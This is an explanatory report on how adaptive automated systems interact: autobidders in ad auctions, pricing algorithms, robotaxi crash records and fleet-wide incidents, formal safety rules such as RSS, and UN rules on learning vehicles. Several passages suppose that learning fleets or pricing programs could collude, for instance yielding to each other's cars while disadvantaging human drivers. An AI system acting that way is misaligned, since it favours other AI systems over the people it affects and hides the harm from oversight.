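Online advertisers have handed more decisions to adaptive software than retailers have. An advertiser typically sets a goal, such as four dollars of sales for every dollar spent, and a program called an autobidder bids in each auction for the advertiser. The autobidder raises its bids when it is beating the goal and lowers them when it is falling short. It competes mostly against other autobidders that adjust their bids in the same way.

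In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems* (2024), Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues at Google found that even simple autobidders often fail to settle. Their bids can cycle or follow patterns that nearly repeat but never exactly do. With two bidders, there can also be two stable outcomes, and the starting bids determine which one they reach (*Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, 2024).

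Two stable outcomes could arise in auctions where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. If advertiser A bids high, advertiser B pays more for whatever it wins, misses its goal and bids less. A then pays less for what it wins, so it can afford to keep bidding high. The reverse happens if B starts ahead. Two identical programs with identical goals could therefore get very different results for years because of what happened in their first week.

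Paes Leme and colleagues also proved that groups of autobidders can reproduce logic gates, the basic components of computers, so predicting a large market could be as hard as predicting the output of a large circuit. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) extends this work from nearly repeating patterns to chaos.

These findings come from mathematical models of a system in daily use, not from records of real auctions going wrong, and they resemble the instability results for routes. Bidding provably converges under some conditions, for example in one kind of auction when small random changes disturb the bids. Instability also doesn't have to be harmful. The 2024 survey describes a line of work begun by Gaitonde and colleagues whose guarantee holds whether or not the bids converge.

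Advertising provides one piece of field evidence about competitors sharing software. The 2021 petrol draft cites Decarolis and Rovigatti, who found that competing advertisers paid less when they bid through the same intermediary, at the platform's expense. Two taxi companies that bought their driving software from the same supplier would be in a similar position.

### From prices to driving

A price-setting program gets feedback on a price within hours or days and can then change it. A self-driving car gets feedback on a merge within seconds, but its policy changes only with a new release. A fleet can therefore record a million merges in which neither side adapts, while both sellers in a pricing experiment can adjust in each of its million periods. The slow, mutual learning that Calvano and colleagues found would take a fleet far longer, unless its software could adapt between releases by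 using a record of past encounters, as language models do with past prices.

The sellers in these markets also keep facing the same rivals, as fleets do but individual cars mostly don't. The fall in profit gain from 85% to 20% among newly paired sellers suggests that this sort of coordination depends on a shared history. That is reassuring for individual cars, but two fleets could build up such a history if their cars can recognise each other.

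The comparison is weakest for exploration. A seller that tries a bad price loses only a few sales, so Calvano's sellers could choose prices at random hundreds of thousands of times. A car cannot try random manoeuvres in traffic, so its maker has to do most of the exploring in simulation, against a guess at what the rival's cars will do. The first meeting of two fleets would then resemble that of the newly paired sellers. Those sellers went on learning and soon recovered, but the cars would have to wait for the next software release to adapt.

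If high prices come from too little exploration, as the critics argue, "collusion" may be the wrong word for them, but the same problem could affect cars, which can explore even less. Cars also can't easily use the synchronous updating that prevents collusion in theory, because it requires estimating the results of actions not taken. A seller with a good model of its customers could estimate what every other price would have earned, but a car at a merge has much less information for such estimates.

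The strict form of punishment is unlikely on the road because it would be physically dangerous. A price war costs sellers money for a few periods and gives customers lower prices. The equivalent in traffic would be blocking or tailgating a car that had cut in, which a safety check should catch. A milder form, in which each fleet yields less to the other after being cut off more often, could pass such checks.

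Two fleets might also learn to cooperate at other road users' expense, as pricing algorithms did at customers' expense in experiments. They could give way readily to each other's cars and much less readily to everyone else, including human drivers. Each company's own figures would look good, and so would the record of encounters between the two fleets. Nobody has reported such behaviour, but it would be difficult to find. Economists had the price changes of some 16,000 petrol stations over three years and still had to guess which stations were using pricing software. The closest public equivalent for driving is a set of nine-second recordings from one company's cars.

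## Robotaxi fleets on public roads: crash rates and incident reports

The fullest public record of robotaxi behavior covers crashes. Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Waymo also publishes how far its cars drive, so researchers can calculate how often they crash. The record is very encouraging about how robotaxis behave among human drivers, but it contains much less about how they behave among each other. Most of the evidence on that comes from news reports and videos.

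### Waymo's crash rate

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
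| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Multiplying the first row by 271.3 gives about 182 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,023 for human drivers over the same distance, a difference of 841. Waymo counts every crash involving contact with a moving Waymo, whoever was at fault.

Waymo builds the human figure in three steps.

1. It takes police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, for passenger vehicles only and without freeways.
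2. It gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.
3. For injury crashes, it corrects for the 32% that nobody reports to the police. Every 68 reports then stand for 100 crashes, so it divides the rate by 0.68.

Without the last step, the human rate would be 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

The rates count each vehicle in a crash separately, so a collision between two moving Waymos counts twice. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100 miles. The second figure is the one to compare with a fleet's record.

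When Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records of human crashes leave out such vehicles too. This keeps the comparison fair, but it excludes one of the main ways a car can affect others. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a federal report, describes an example from San Francisco in October 2025. A Waymo signalled left and slowed to a stop in its lane, preparing to move into the turning lane, and allegedly contributed to a collision between two SUVs.

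Waymo also pools the miles from all its software releases, since smaller samples would give less certain results. If one release interacted badly with other cars and the next fixed the problem, the average would barely change.

### Checks by outside researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by car insurers, checked Waymo's record using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from mid-2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Of 736 crashes involving automated cars from all companies, they judged that 159 were or might be serious enough to report. Sixty-four of these involved a driverless Waymo, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate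 was 81% lower.

The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in some cities. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not add unreported crashes. Waymo weights its figure toward the dense streets where its cars work. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 would be about half the human rate.

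Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside, which also lowers the injury figures because there are fewer people to injure. Doyeon Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash of a given severity causes injury. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that its airbag deployment rate is as far below the rate for human-driven cars as its injury rate is.

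Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, quoted in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), said that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results apply only to Waymo, in its current state and locations. They add that a crash rate below the human average does not make a fleet "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

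The types of crash that remain give evidence about how robotaxis and other drivers interact. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the smaller IIHS sample, driverless Waymos ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often, but the sample was too small to rule out no difference in that rate.

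Jang compared driverless cars from several companies with a national sample of human crashes and found a related pattern in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way. The automated car was standing still in 65% of them, compared with 6% for human-driven cars in the same position. A robotaxi that stops to avoid hitting something can still be hit by others. It may also stop where other drivers expect it to keep moving, though neither study shows how often that causes a crash.

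### How rarely robotaxis have met

In the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles and human drivers about 222 billion, which put Waymo's share at roughly 0.02%. By June 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week. Even if all of those miles were in the four urban areas that the IIHS study covered, they would be about 0.25% of the traffic there. The share is higher in city centres, where robotaxis cluster.

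A simple model shows why a record from such roads says little about roads where most cars are automated. Let x be the share of automated cars in traffic, h an automated car's crash rate if all the other cars had human drivers, and a its rate if all the others were automated. Leaving aside crashes that involve no second car,

crash rate = (1 − x)h + xa.

When x is close to zero, the result is almost exactly h, whatever a is. If the human average is 1, Waymo's 82% reduction makes h equal to 0.18. If another automated car were ten times as dangerous to meet as a human driver, a would be 1.8. With x at 0.25%, the crash rate would then be 0.184, which is still a reduction of about 82%. With x at 50%, it would be 0.99, about the same as for human drivers today.

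Nothing suggests that the true ratio is near ten. It could well be below one, since two cautious cars that both watch the road in every direction should rarely collide. In simulation, Gigaflow's cars drove among copies of themselves and went millions of kilometres between incidents. Waymo's crash rate would look the same whether the ratio was ten or below one.

An average failure rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-1,000 chance of stalling each day. If the failures are independent, about one car stalls each day, and more than five stall on the same day only once every four or five years. If one shared fault causes every stall, all 1,000 cars stall at once, about once every three years. Both fleets average the same number of failures per mile, but only the second can have enough cars stalled at once to block a city's traffic.

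### Collisions between robotaxis

Robotaxis have hit one another, at low speed and mostly for ordinary reasons. According to a report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut, two driverless Waymos were leaving neighbouring spaces in a Phoenix car park in July 2025. The first backed out and stopped, preparing to drive forward and to the left. The second then backed out of the space on that side. While the second was still reversing, the first drove forward at about 5 mph and hit it. Nobody was hurt, but both cars had to be towed.

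This incident is the closest in the reports to a coordination failure between copies of the same software. Each car was making a sensible manoeuvre, but neither waited for the other to finish. The report describes what happened but not why, so it is unclear whether one car failed to detect the other, misjudged where it would go or predicted that it would stop.

Another report reproduced by Platform Aeronaut covers a collision in Mesa, Arizona, a month earlier. One Waymo was passing another that had stopped when a passenger opened the front door, which hit the other car's mirror. Waymo (2025) lists another crash report involving two of its cars, one of which was parked. Teoh and colleagues mention two minor sideswipes in April and May 2023 between cars run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors.

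None of these five collisions involved cars from two different companies, but this is weak evidence of safety because cars from different companies have rarely met on the road. If one car in 400 is a robotaxi, and meeting one is as risky as meeting a human driver, we would expect fewer than one of Waymo's about 182 injury crashes to involve another robotaxi.

### Many cars making the same choice

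Failures involving several robotaxis have usually caused noise or delay rather than injuries, and many came from shared software. In August 2024, neighbours of a San Francisco car park complained that Waymos were honking at one another during the night. To prevent slow-speed collisions, Waymo had added a feature that sounded the horn when another car reversed too close. The feature was useful on the street, but in a car park full of Waymos moving in and out of spaces, the cars kept triggering one another's horns. Waymo said it had not expected this to happen so often in its own car parks, and changed the software.

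A test of one car would have missed the honking problem. Alone or among human drivers, the car would have honked at the right moments. The problem appeared only when many copies shared a small space. But the software did not change as the cars drove, so Waymo could have found the problem by simulating a busy car park, without predicting how any of the cars would learn.

A fault shared across a fleet can also cause the same collision more than once. CarExpert reported that Waymo recalled 444 cars after two minor collisions in Arizona, because a software error could make the cars wrongly predict how a towed vehicle would move. Two Waymos had hit the same pickup truck minutes apart while a tow truck was pulling it at an odd angle. The second Waymo was much more likely to repeat the first one's error than a second human driver would have been, because both cars were running the same program.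 The shared software also made the fault easier to fix, since Waymo could correct it in every car with one update.

In November 2026, 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. According to *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026), which relies on a driver's video, the van had apparently been parked in a traffic lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from going around it. If so, waiting was a lawful and fairly reasonable choice for each car. A human driver might have waited too, but at least one of 23 drivers would probably have crossed the line or turned around. More Waymos kept arriving, which suggests that their routing didn't account for the growing queue. Herger's post includes no statement from Waymo about the cause or a remedy.

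Empty Waymos also crowded a cul-de-sac in Atlanta in 2026. A shared routing rule could cause this by itself, as in the two-road model, where cars with the same information all chose the same road. Other causes are possible, and the crowding alone doesn't show that the cars responded to one another.

The most disruptive case of 2026 happened in San Francisco after the Fourth of July fireworks. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes Waymos that ran out of battery in heavy traffic and stopped in the road, some at junctions full of pedestrians. Waymo employees and the fire department took several hours to clear them.

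A jam like this can make itself worse, because each stranded car slows the traffic behind it and gives other electric cars more time to run down their batteries. A fleet whose cars have similar batteries and follow the same charging rule is especially vulnerable, because many of its cars may run low at about the same time. Sending cars to charge earlier before a big event, or keeping some of them out of the area, would reduce the risk without requiring the cars to drive better.

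### When too many cars ask for help

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 exposed a different shared weakness. Traffic lights failed across much of the city, and Waymos stopped at and around junctions. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm what they should do. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that the workers fell behind, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, then announced a software update that would give cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

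A hypothetical example shows how such a backlog can form. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote workers, who can each answer 60 requests an hour, or 600 in total. If each car asks for help once every ten hours, the workers get 100 requests an hour. Then the traffic lights fail. Each moving car reaches 20 junctions without working lights an hour and asks for help at one in five, so it makes four requests an hour. The workers can now keep only 150 cars moving (150 × 4 = 600), while the other 850 wait for an answer.

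The backlog stops growing at that point, but only because a waiting car doesn't reach any more junctions. If the cars asked for help at one junction in 50, the whole fleet would make 400 requests an hour and the workers could keep up. A software change can therefore be a better remedy than hiring more staff. But the cars then have to make more of these decisions alone, so the safety of each decision matters more.

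A test with one car would not have revealed this failure either, because a single Waymo at a dark junction would have requested help and received it within seconds. The cars affected one another partly by blocking the road and partly by competing for the same few remote staff. Rival fleets with separate remote staff would not compete for help in this way, though one company's stranded cars could still cause a wave of requests from another's.

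### Meetings between different companies' cars

*Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays the account of Chase Dowling, who was riding in a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, in Austin in early November 2026. A Waymo turned right at a traffic light into the wrong lane and stopped facing the Cybercab. A second Waymo then came up behind, so the Cybercab could not easily reverse. Dowling's photographs show the three cars, but Alvarez reports no explanation or remedy from either company.

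It resembles the head-on standoff in the simulations by Sisask and colleagues, but the cause seems to have been different. By Dowling's account, it began when one car made a bad turn, which would have blocked a human driver too. It may have been harder to resolve because the cars belonged to two companies. A human driver could have waved the second Waymo back or edged around the first, but none of the three cars had a driver.

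Such meetings will become more common. Alvarez reports that Tesla had more than 1,000 vehicles registered for its robotaxi service in Texas by late October 2026. The meetings could also go more smoothly, because a company that has recorded several standoffs can train its cars to get out of them. But if both companies train their cars to reverse, or both train them to wait, the cars could still get stuck.

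### Whether learning played a part

All of these incidents can be explained without assuming that the cars were learning while in operation. The horns followed a fixed rule, the stranded cars ran out of charge, and the cars at dark junctions waited for people. The wrong turn in Austin may have been a trained network's mistake, but the network could have made it without learning at the time.

The fleets learned between releases, when engineers corrected what had gone wrong in earlier incidents. A correction can also change what other road users learn. If Waymo's cars stop hesitating at dark junctions, human drivers who are used to going first will have to adjust, as they may already be doing in response to the company's more assertive driving in general. None of the incident reports covers how drivers adjust to such corrections.

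Robotaxis that work well alone have caused trouble together several times, even though most of them had the same maker and ran the same program. There is no documented case in which robotaxis from two companies learned from each other and both drove worse because of it, but researchers could hardly detect one from the crash data. The federal form has a field for the software version, which in both the Phoenix and Mesa reports reads "5th Generation ADS, Version 10". To see whether crashes rose after a new release, researchers would also need the miles driven with each version, preferably from both companies.

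### What the reports leave out

The most important missing number is how often automated cars encounter one another. Two sideswipes between Cruise cars would be worrying in 1,000 close encounters but reassuring in ten million. Companies could count these encounters, because a robotaxi's sensors record the vehicles around it and many robotaxis are easy to recognise. A useful count would separate encounters with the same company's cars from those with a rival's, and include near misses and hard braking as well as collisions.

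IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, so nobody outside the other companies can tell how often their cars crash per mile. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports can alert regulators to dangers, but that comparisons need a measure of how many chances there were for an incident.

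Collisions between robotaxis are also hard to find in the reports. Teoh and colleagues say that the number meant to link reports of the same incident is specific to each company, and they want one number shared by every company that reports the crash. Jang disagrees, because the number already links hundreds of reports filed by different organisations. But Jang's examples pair Cruise with its owner, General Motors, and Waymo with Transdev, the contractor that employs its test drivers. They don't show that the number would link reports from two rivals whose cars had hit each other.

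Researchers' filters can remove the relevant cases. Both Jang and the IIHS team excluded crashes that were not on public roads, which makes sense when comparing robotaxi crashes with police records. But robotaxis are most likely to crowd together in car parks and depots, and the Phoenix collision happened in one. NHTSA also raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. Researchers no longer have to sort through hundreds of trivial scrapes, but some of those may be early signs that two companies' cars interact badly.

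The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin, and notes that such delays rarely appear in the federal data. A delay can be fatal even without a collision. Cities could use their emergency services to record these cases, including the time lost and the number of automated cars involved, and compare them with delays caused by human drivers.

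## Safety rules that do not depend on predicting the learners

The strongest reply to the original argument is that we can call learning cars safe without understanding how they interact. If each car stays within limits that rule out a collision whatever the others might reasonably do, it doesn't matter what they learn. Regulators could also limit when a car may learn, so that its policy never changes between tests.

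### Why Mobileye wanted a proof

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, set out the best-known version of the first idea. They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and thought test driving could never establish the safety people would expect of machines. Their target was one fatal accident per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they gave for human drivers. At 30 mph, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, over 100 times what Waymo's driverless cars had covered by June 2026. Even in a test of that length, a car that caused one fatal accident per billion hours on average would have about a 37% chance of causing none. Any change to the planning software would also mean repeating the test.

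They argued that simulation doesn't get around this. Even if a simulator matches reality for one driving policy, the next policy might very occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers, and the simulator may not include their confusion. So they looked for a property of the car's own behaviour that they could prove for a wide range of behaviour by other road users.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five rules of careful driving into formulas. A car must not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly or take the right of way when others haven't given it. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. RSS aims to ensure that a car never causes a crash. It can't ensure that the car is never in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it close in.

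### The following distance

Suppose that a rear car travels at speed vᵣ behind a front car at speed v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, b_f. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case it spends that time accelerating at rate a, and only then brakes at rate bᵣ. To stop without a collision, it needs an initial gap of at least

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/(2bᵣ) − v_f²/(2b_f),

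or zero if this is negative. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's.

In one example, both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, acceleration is 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s².

| Part of the calculation | Metres |
|---|---|
| Rear car travels for 0.5 s at its original speed | 10 |
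| Extra distance from accelerating during that time | 0.25 |
| Rear car brakes from 21 m/s to a stop | 55.1 |
| Front car brakes from 20 m/s to a stop | −25 |
| Gap needed | 40.4 |

Comparing the two stopping points is enough to tell whether the cars collide, because the front car brakes harder. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, it stays faster until it stops, so the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped. At this speed, a 40-metre gap is about two seconds of driving, the longest setting available to the Nashville cars.

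The formula uses the front car's speed and hardest braking, but not its policy. The car might brake because it is experimenting, because it has learned to discourage tailgaters, or because a dog ran into the road. In each case, 40 metres is enough, provided the car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Learning can change how often it brakes hard without affecting the proof.

### From two cars to a whole road

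The formula covers one emergency, but the proof extends it to an entire trip. As long as the gap is larger than d, the rear car may drive in any way. When the gap falls to d, the car has ρ seconds before it must brake at rate bᵣ or harder, and it keeps braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. It can't hit the front car during this time, because d allows for the worst case. If the gap becomes safe, the same reasoning applies again. If the car has stopped, it must wait for a safe gap before setting off. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022), such rules are useful because they reduce future safety to a condition the car can check now.

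In traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each neighbour, then obeys the strictest one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the rules so that these limits don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another vehicle approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

A similar formula gives a safe sideways distance. Two cars on the same road can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so they need to respond only when both distances are unsafe. If they were already side by side, for example, they must stop moving towards each other. Applying the same reasoning to every pair of cars, the proof shows that if all the cars on a multi-lane road follow the rules, none collide. Junctions are harder because a safe response to one car can conflict with a safe response to another on a different route, so the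 model needs extra rules about priority.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies proofs, to check the rule for following another car. It also converted the verified model into code for simulated cars in a way that preserves the proof. It covers only movement along a lane.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the car's measurements are correct. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 m/s when it is really 18, the rule will allow a gap of 40.4 metres when the worst case requires 45.1. If the sensors miss the front car altogether, the car cannot apply the rule. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing separately, using at least two independent systems to detect each object. They argue that engineers can test sensing on recorded data, because recognising a car depends much less on other drivers' reactions than planning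 does. That seems right, but it means part of the safety case rests on statistical evidence rather than proof.

Other drivers can also break the rules. Hasuo therefore calls it unrealistic to expect zero accidents, and suggests that the rules could help decide who was liable. But people can still be hurt even if a car has obeyed every rule and isn't to blame, such as when another car runs into it while it is standing still. Hasuo also points out that researchers have to prove a separate rule for each of a huge number of kinds of driving situation.

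Overly cautious assumptions can also block traffic. If the rear car assumed that the front car could stop instantly, it would need a gap of 65.4 metres instead of 40.4. With cars five metres long, a lane could then carry about 1,020 cars an hour instead of 1,590. Assuming that the front car brakes more gently frees up road space, but makes it more likely that a real car will brake harder than the proof assumes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set these braking values.

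Keeping a safe distance can delay a robotaxi more as other drivers learn. In the Waymo recordings, drivers cutting in left a median gap of 7.6 metres. With the settings above, a robotaxi travelling at 10 m/s behind a car at 12 m/s needs about 11 metres, so it would have to slow down. If drivers learn to cut in more often, the robotaxi's passengers lose more time, although the rule still prevents collisions.

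### Checking a neural network's plans

A large neural network is too complex for anyone to prove that it obeys such rules. Hasuo describes a workaround called the simplex architecture. A complex controller drives most of the time, while a simple module checks whether the car is about to violate its safety condition. If so, the module hands control to a basic controller that carries out the prescribed response, such as braking. The proof covers the module and the basic controller, so the complex controller can be a black box. In principle, it could learn while the car is in use, as long as the learning can't alter the check.

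Waymo's onboard check on planned paths follows a similar idea. Waymo says that its main model produces explicit descriptions of objects and roads, which make it easier to check safety while the car is driving. But the same model generates some of the signals for the check, so if the model fails to detect a pedestrian, the planned path and the check may share the error unless another system catches it. Waymo's account includes no formula or proof, so it's hard to compare its guarantee with the one RSS offers.

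Cars that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from perception to decision, may be harder to check because they can have fewer intermediate results to inspect. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, Japan raised concerns at a UN meeting in October 2026 about the difficulty of seeing how such a model reaches a decision, reproducing its behaviour and finding the cause of an accident.

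### Limits on when a car may learn

The main international discussion of limits on learning has been at the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations. During a 2021 discussion of Russia's *Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles* (2021), an expert from CLEPA, an association of car-parts suppliers, said regulators needed to address continuous learning in individual vehicles, as opposed to the fleet.

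Two years later, the carmakers' association OICA presented CLEPA and OICA's *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). An expert from the International Telecommunication Union, another UN body, praised the paper for describing a good practice of testing software, freezing it and then deploying it, and advised regulators to consider a general ban on online learning features in vehicles. France's expert welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, and Japan's expert raised possible concerns about the technology after deployment.

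The forum issued non-binding recommendations rather than a ban. UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, recommends in its *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) that developers validate AI systems before deployment, and that software updates make no significant change to a certified function unless certification resumes. The drafters changed the word "resolution" in the title to "guidance document" because the text was still immature.

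According to a more recent working document, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems in the industry are not trained incrementally in the field. Retraining creates a new version, which must be validated and assessed again before a controlled update. This closely matches what Waymo, Tesla and Pony.ai say they do with their main driving software.

However, the document defines continuous learning as training during operation, which does not cover a car that could adapt through its memory while its weights stayed fixed, as the opponent-shaping agent Shaper does. A rule covering such adaptation would have to limit what the car remembers and how it uses those memories, as well as when its weights change.

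Freezing a fleet's software also does not stop others from learning to exploit it. Piche and colleagues, for example, trained a small language model that learned to exploit a larger, frozen one. Freezing does not prevent the slow drift between companies that retrain on each other's traffic either.

### What the 2026 regulations require

In June 2026 the forum adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that follow the UN's system of vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers countries outside that system, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. As NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains, each participating country still has to work out how to add a global regulation to its national rules.

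Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will be legally adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. China has published a binding national standard that will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system and show that their test environments are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They must also monitor its performance after deployment, and the vehicle must record safety data. The rules rely more on these processes than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the forum's record of UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

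Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, quotes the basic requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", and notes that the draft sets no objective numerical standards. The regulation therefore shares the goal of RSS but lacks the formulas and agreed values that would let an outsider check a particular manoeuvre. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, preferred a standard of no unreasonable risk. It called the collision requirement unachievable, citing blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physical limits on stopping. RSS avoids part of the problem by stating which behaviour by others a car has to allow for.

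GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for later work, so regulators may not decide soon how large a change to a system must be to need new approval. The working group's final proposals for amendments are due by January 2029.

NHTSA's outline of the global regulation lists six subjects, including interactions between the vehicle and its user, but none is specifically about interactions between automated vehicles. The safety case, which is the manufacturer's documented argument that the vehicle is safe, could still cover them. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that the safety case must cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and complains that the draft doesn't define how many are enough. In San Francisco or Austin, a manufacturer can certainly foresee that its cars will meet another company's robotaxis, but it may not be able to foresee how those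 robotaxis will drive after their next software release.

### The Dutch proposal on updates

In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through manufacturers' processes rather than through technical requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Each manufacturer would run an AI management system covering data, model development, testing, control of changes and monitoring in use. This would avoid special AI tests for each product and the need to re-approve model updates, moving away from the 2024 guidance on renewed certification.

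A long wait for approval can delay useful changes, such as the software update Waymo planned after the San Francisco power cut to help its cars get through dark junctions. Re-approval also might not catch bad interactions. An authority that tested each release separately would miss the instability in the two-road model, just as the two companies did.

An authority that reviews every major update could ask two companies for their latest software and run both in the same simulator. If major updates didn't need re-approval, it could do this only if audits required something similar. A compromise would be to let small fixes through quickly and require a joint test when an update changes how a car yields, merges or responds to a standoff.

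### Which harms these rules cover

The case for doing without prediction is strongest for collisions. A car that measures its surroundings correctly and keeps a safe distance won't hit the car ahead, however that car learned to drive, as long as the car ahead stays within the assumed limits. This removes much of the danger when two companies' releases drift toward more assertive driving, because the cars would still have to stop in time. It doesn't remove the danger from a badly behaved road user or from a sensor fault that many cars share.

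These rules don't prevent gridlock, because a stationary car satisfies nearly all of them. Under RSS, two cars that meet head-on must both brake to a stop. Either may then reverse, but neither has to, so they can stay there indefinitely without breaking a rule. The following-distance rule doesn't ensure string stability either. A car whose gap has become too short must brake firmly, which may make the car behind slow more sharply than the car in front did. The rule also can't stop a fleet operator from sending all its cars down the same road.

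The UN regulation has a requirement against unreasonable disruption to traffic. British guidance on the draft, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows ordinary interactions, such as joining from a ramp when others must adjust their speed. The requirement could discourage a single car from blocking a junction for no reason. How it would apply to the 23 Waymos that queued behind a van in San Francisco is less clear, since each may have had a lawful reason to wait.

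A safety rule that works for one car can also cause problems when a whole fleet follows it at once. Stopping is usually the safest response to a fault in one car, and China's new standard allows a car to stop in its lane when a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. But if a thousand cars stop in their lanes at once, they can block a city. A faulty update to a shared safety check could cause such a failure by making every car in the fleet treat safe gaps as dangerous.

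According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposed in October 2026 that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures. Britain suggested possible new requirements for cars when expected remote support does not arrive, as happened during the power cut. Neither measure requires anyone to predict what the cars will learn. A company could meet them by staggering its updates and limiting how many cars depend on the same remote staff.

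Unfair outcomes are the hardest for safety rules to cover. Suppose traffic in a motorway lane moves at 20 m/s with gaps of 41 metres. A five-metre car joining at the same speed needs a safe distance both ahead and behind, or about 86 metres in total, so it can't enter unless other cars make room. The safe distances don't determine which cars should do so. A fleet could learn to open gaps only for its own cars without causing a collision.

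Monitoring after deployment might not reveal this either, because it concentrates on danger. The European Commission has proposed using warning signs such as short following distances. In a test on recorded driving, these signs distinguished crashes from normal driving fairly well. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), from the ITF, an intergovernmental transport body, recommends reporting safety incidents along with the distance driven, and suggests that data on near misses may also be useful. Such data could show whether two fleets were coming dangerously close. To find out whether the fleets were treating other drivers unfairly, regulators would also need to know how long different road users wait at merges and junctions, and which fleets let them in.
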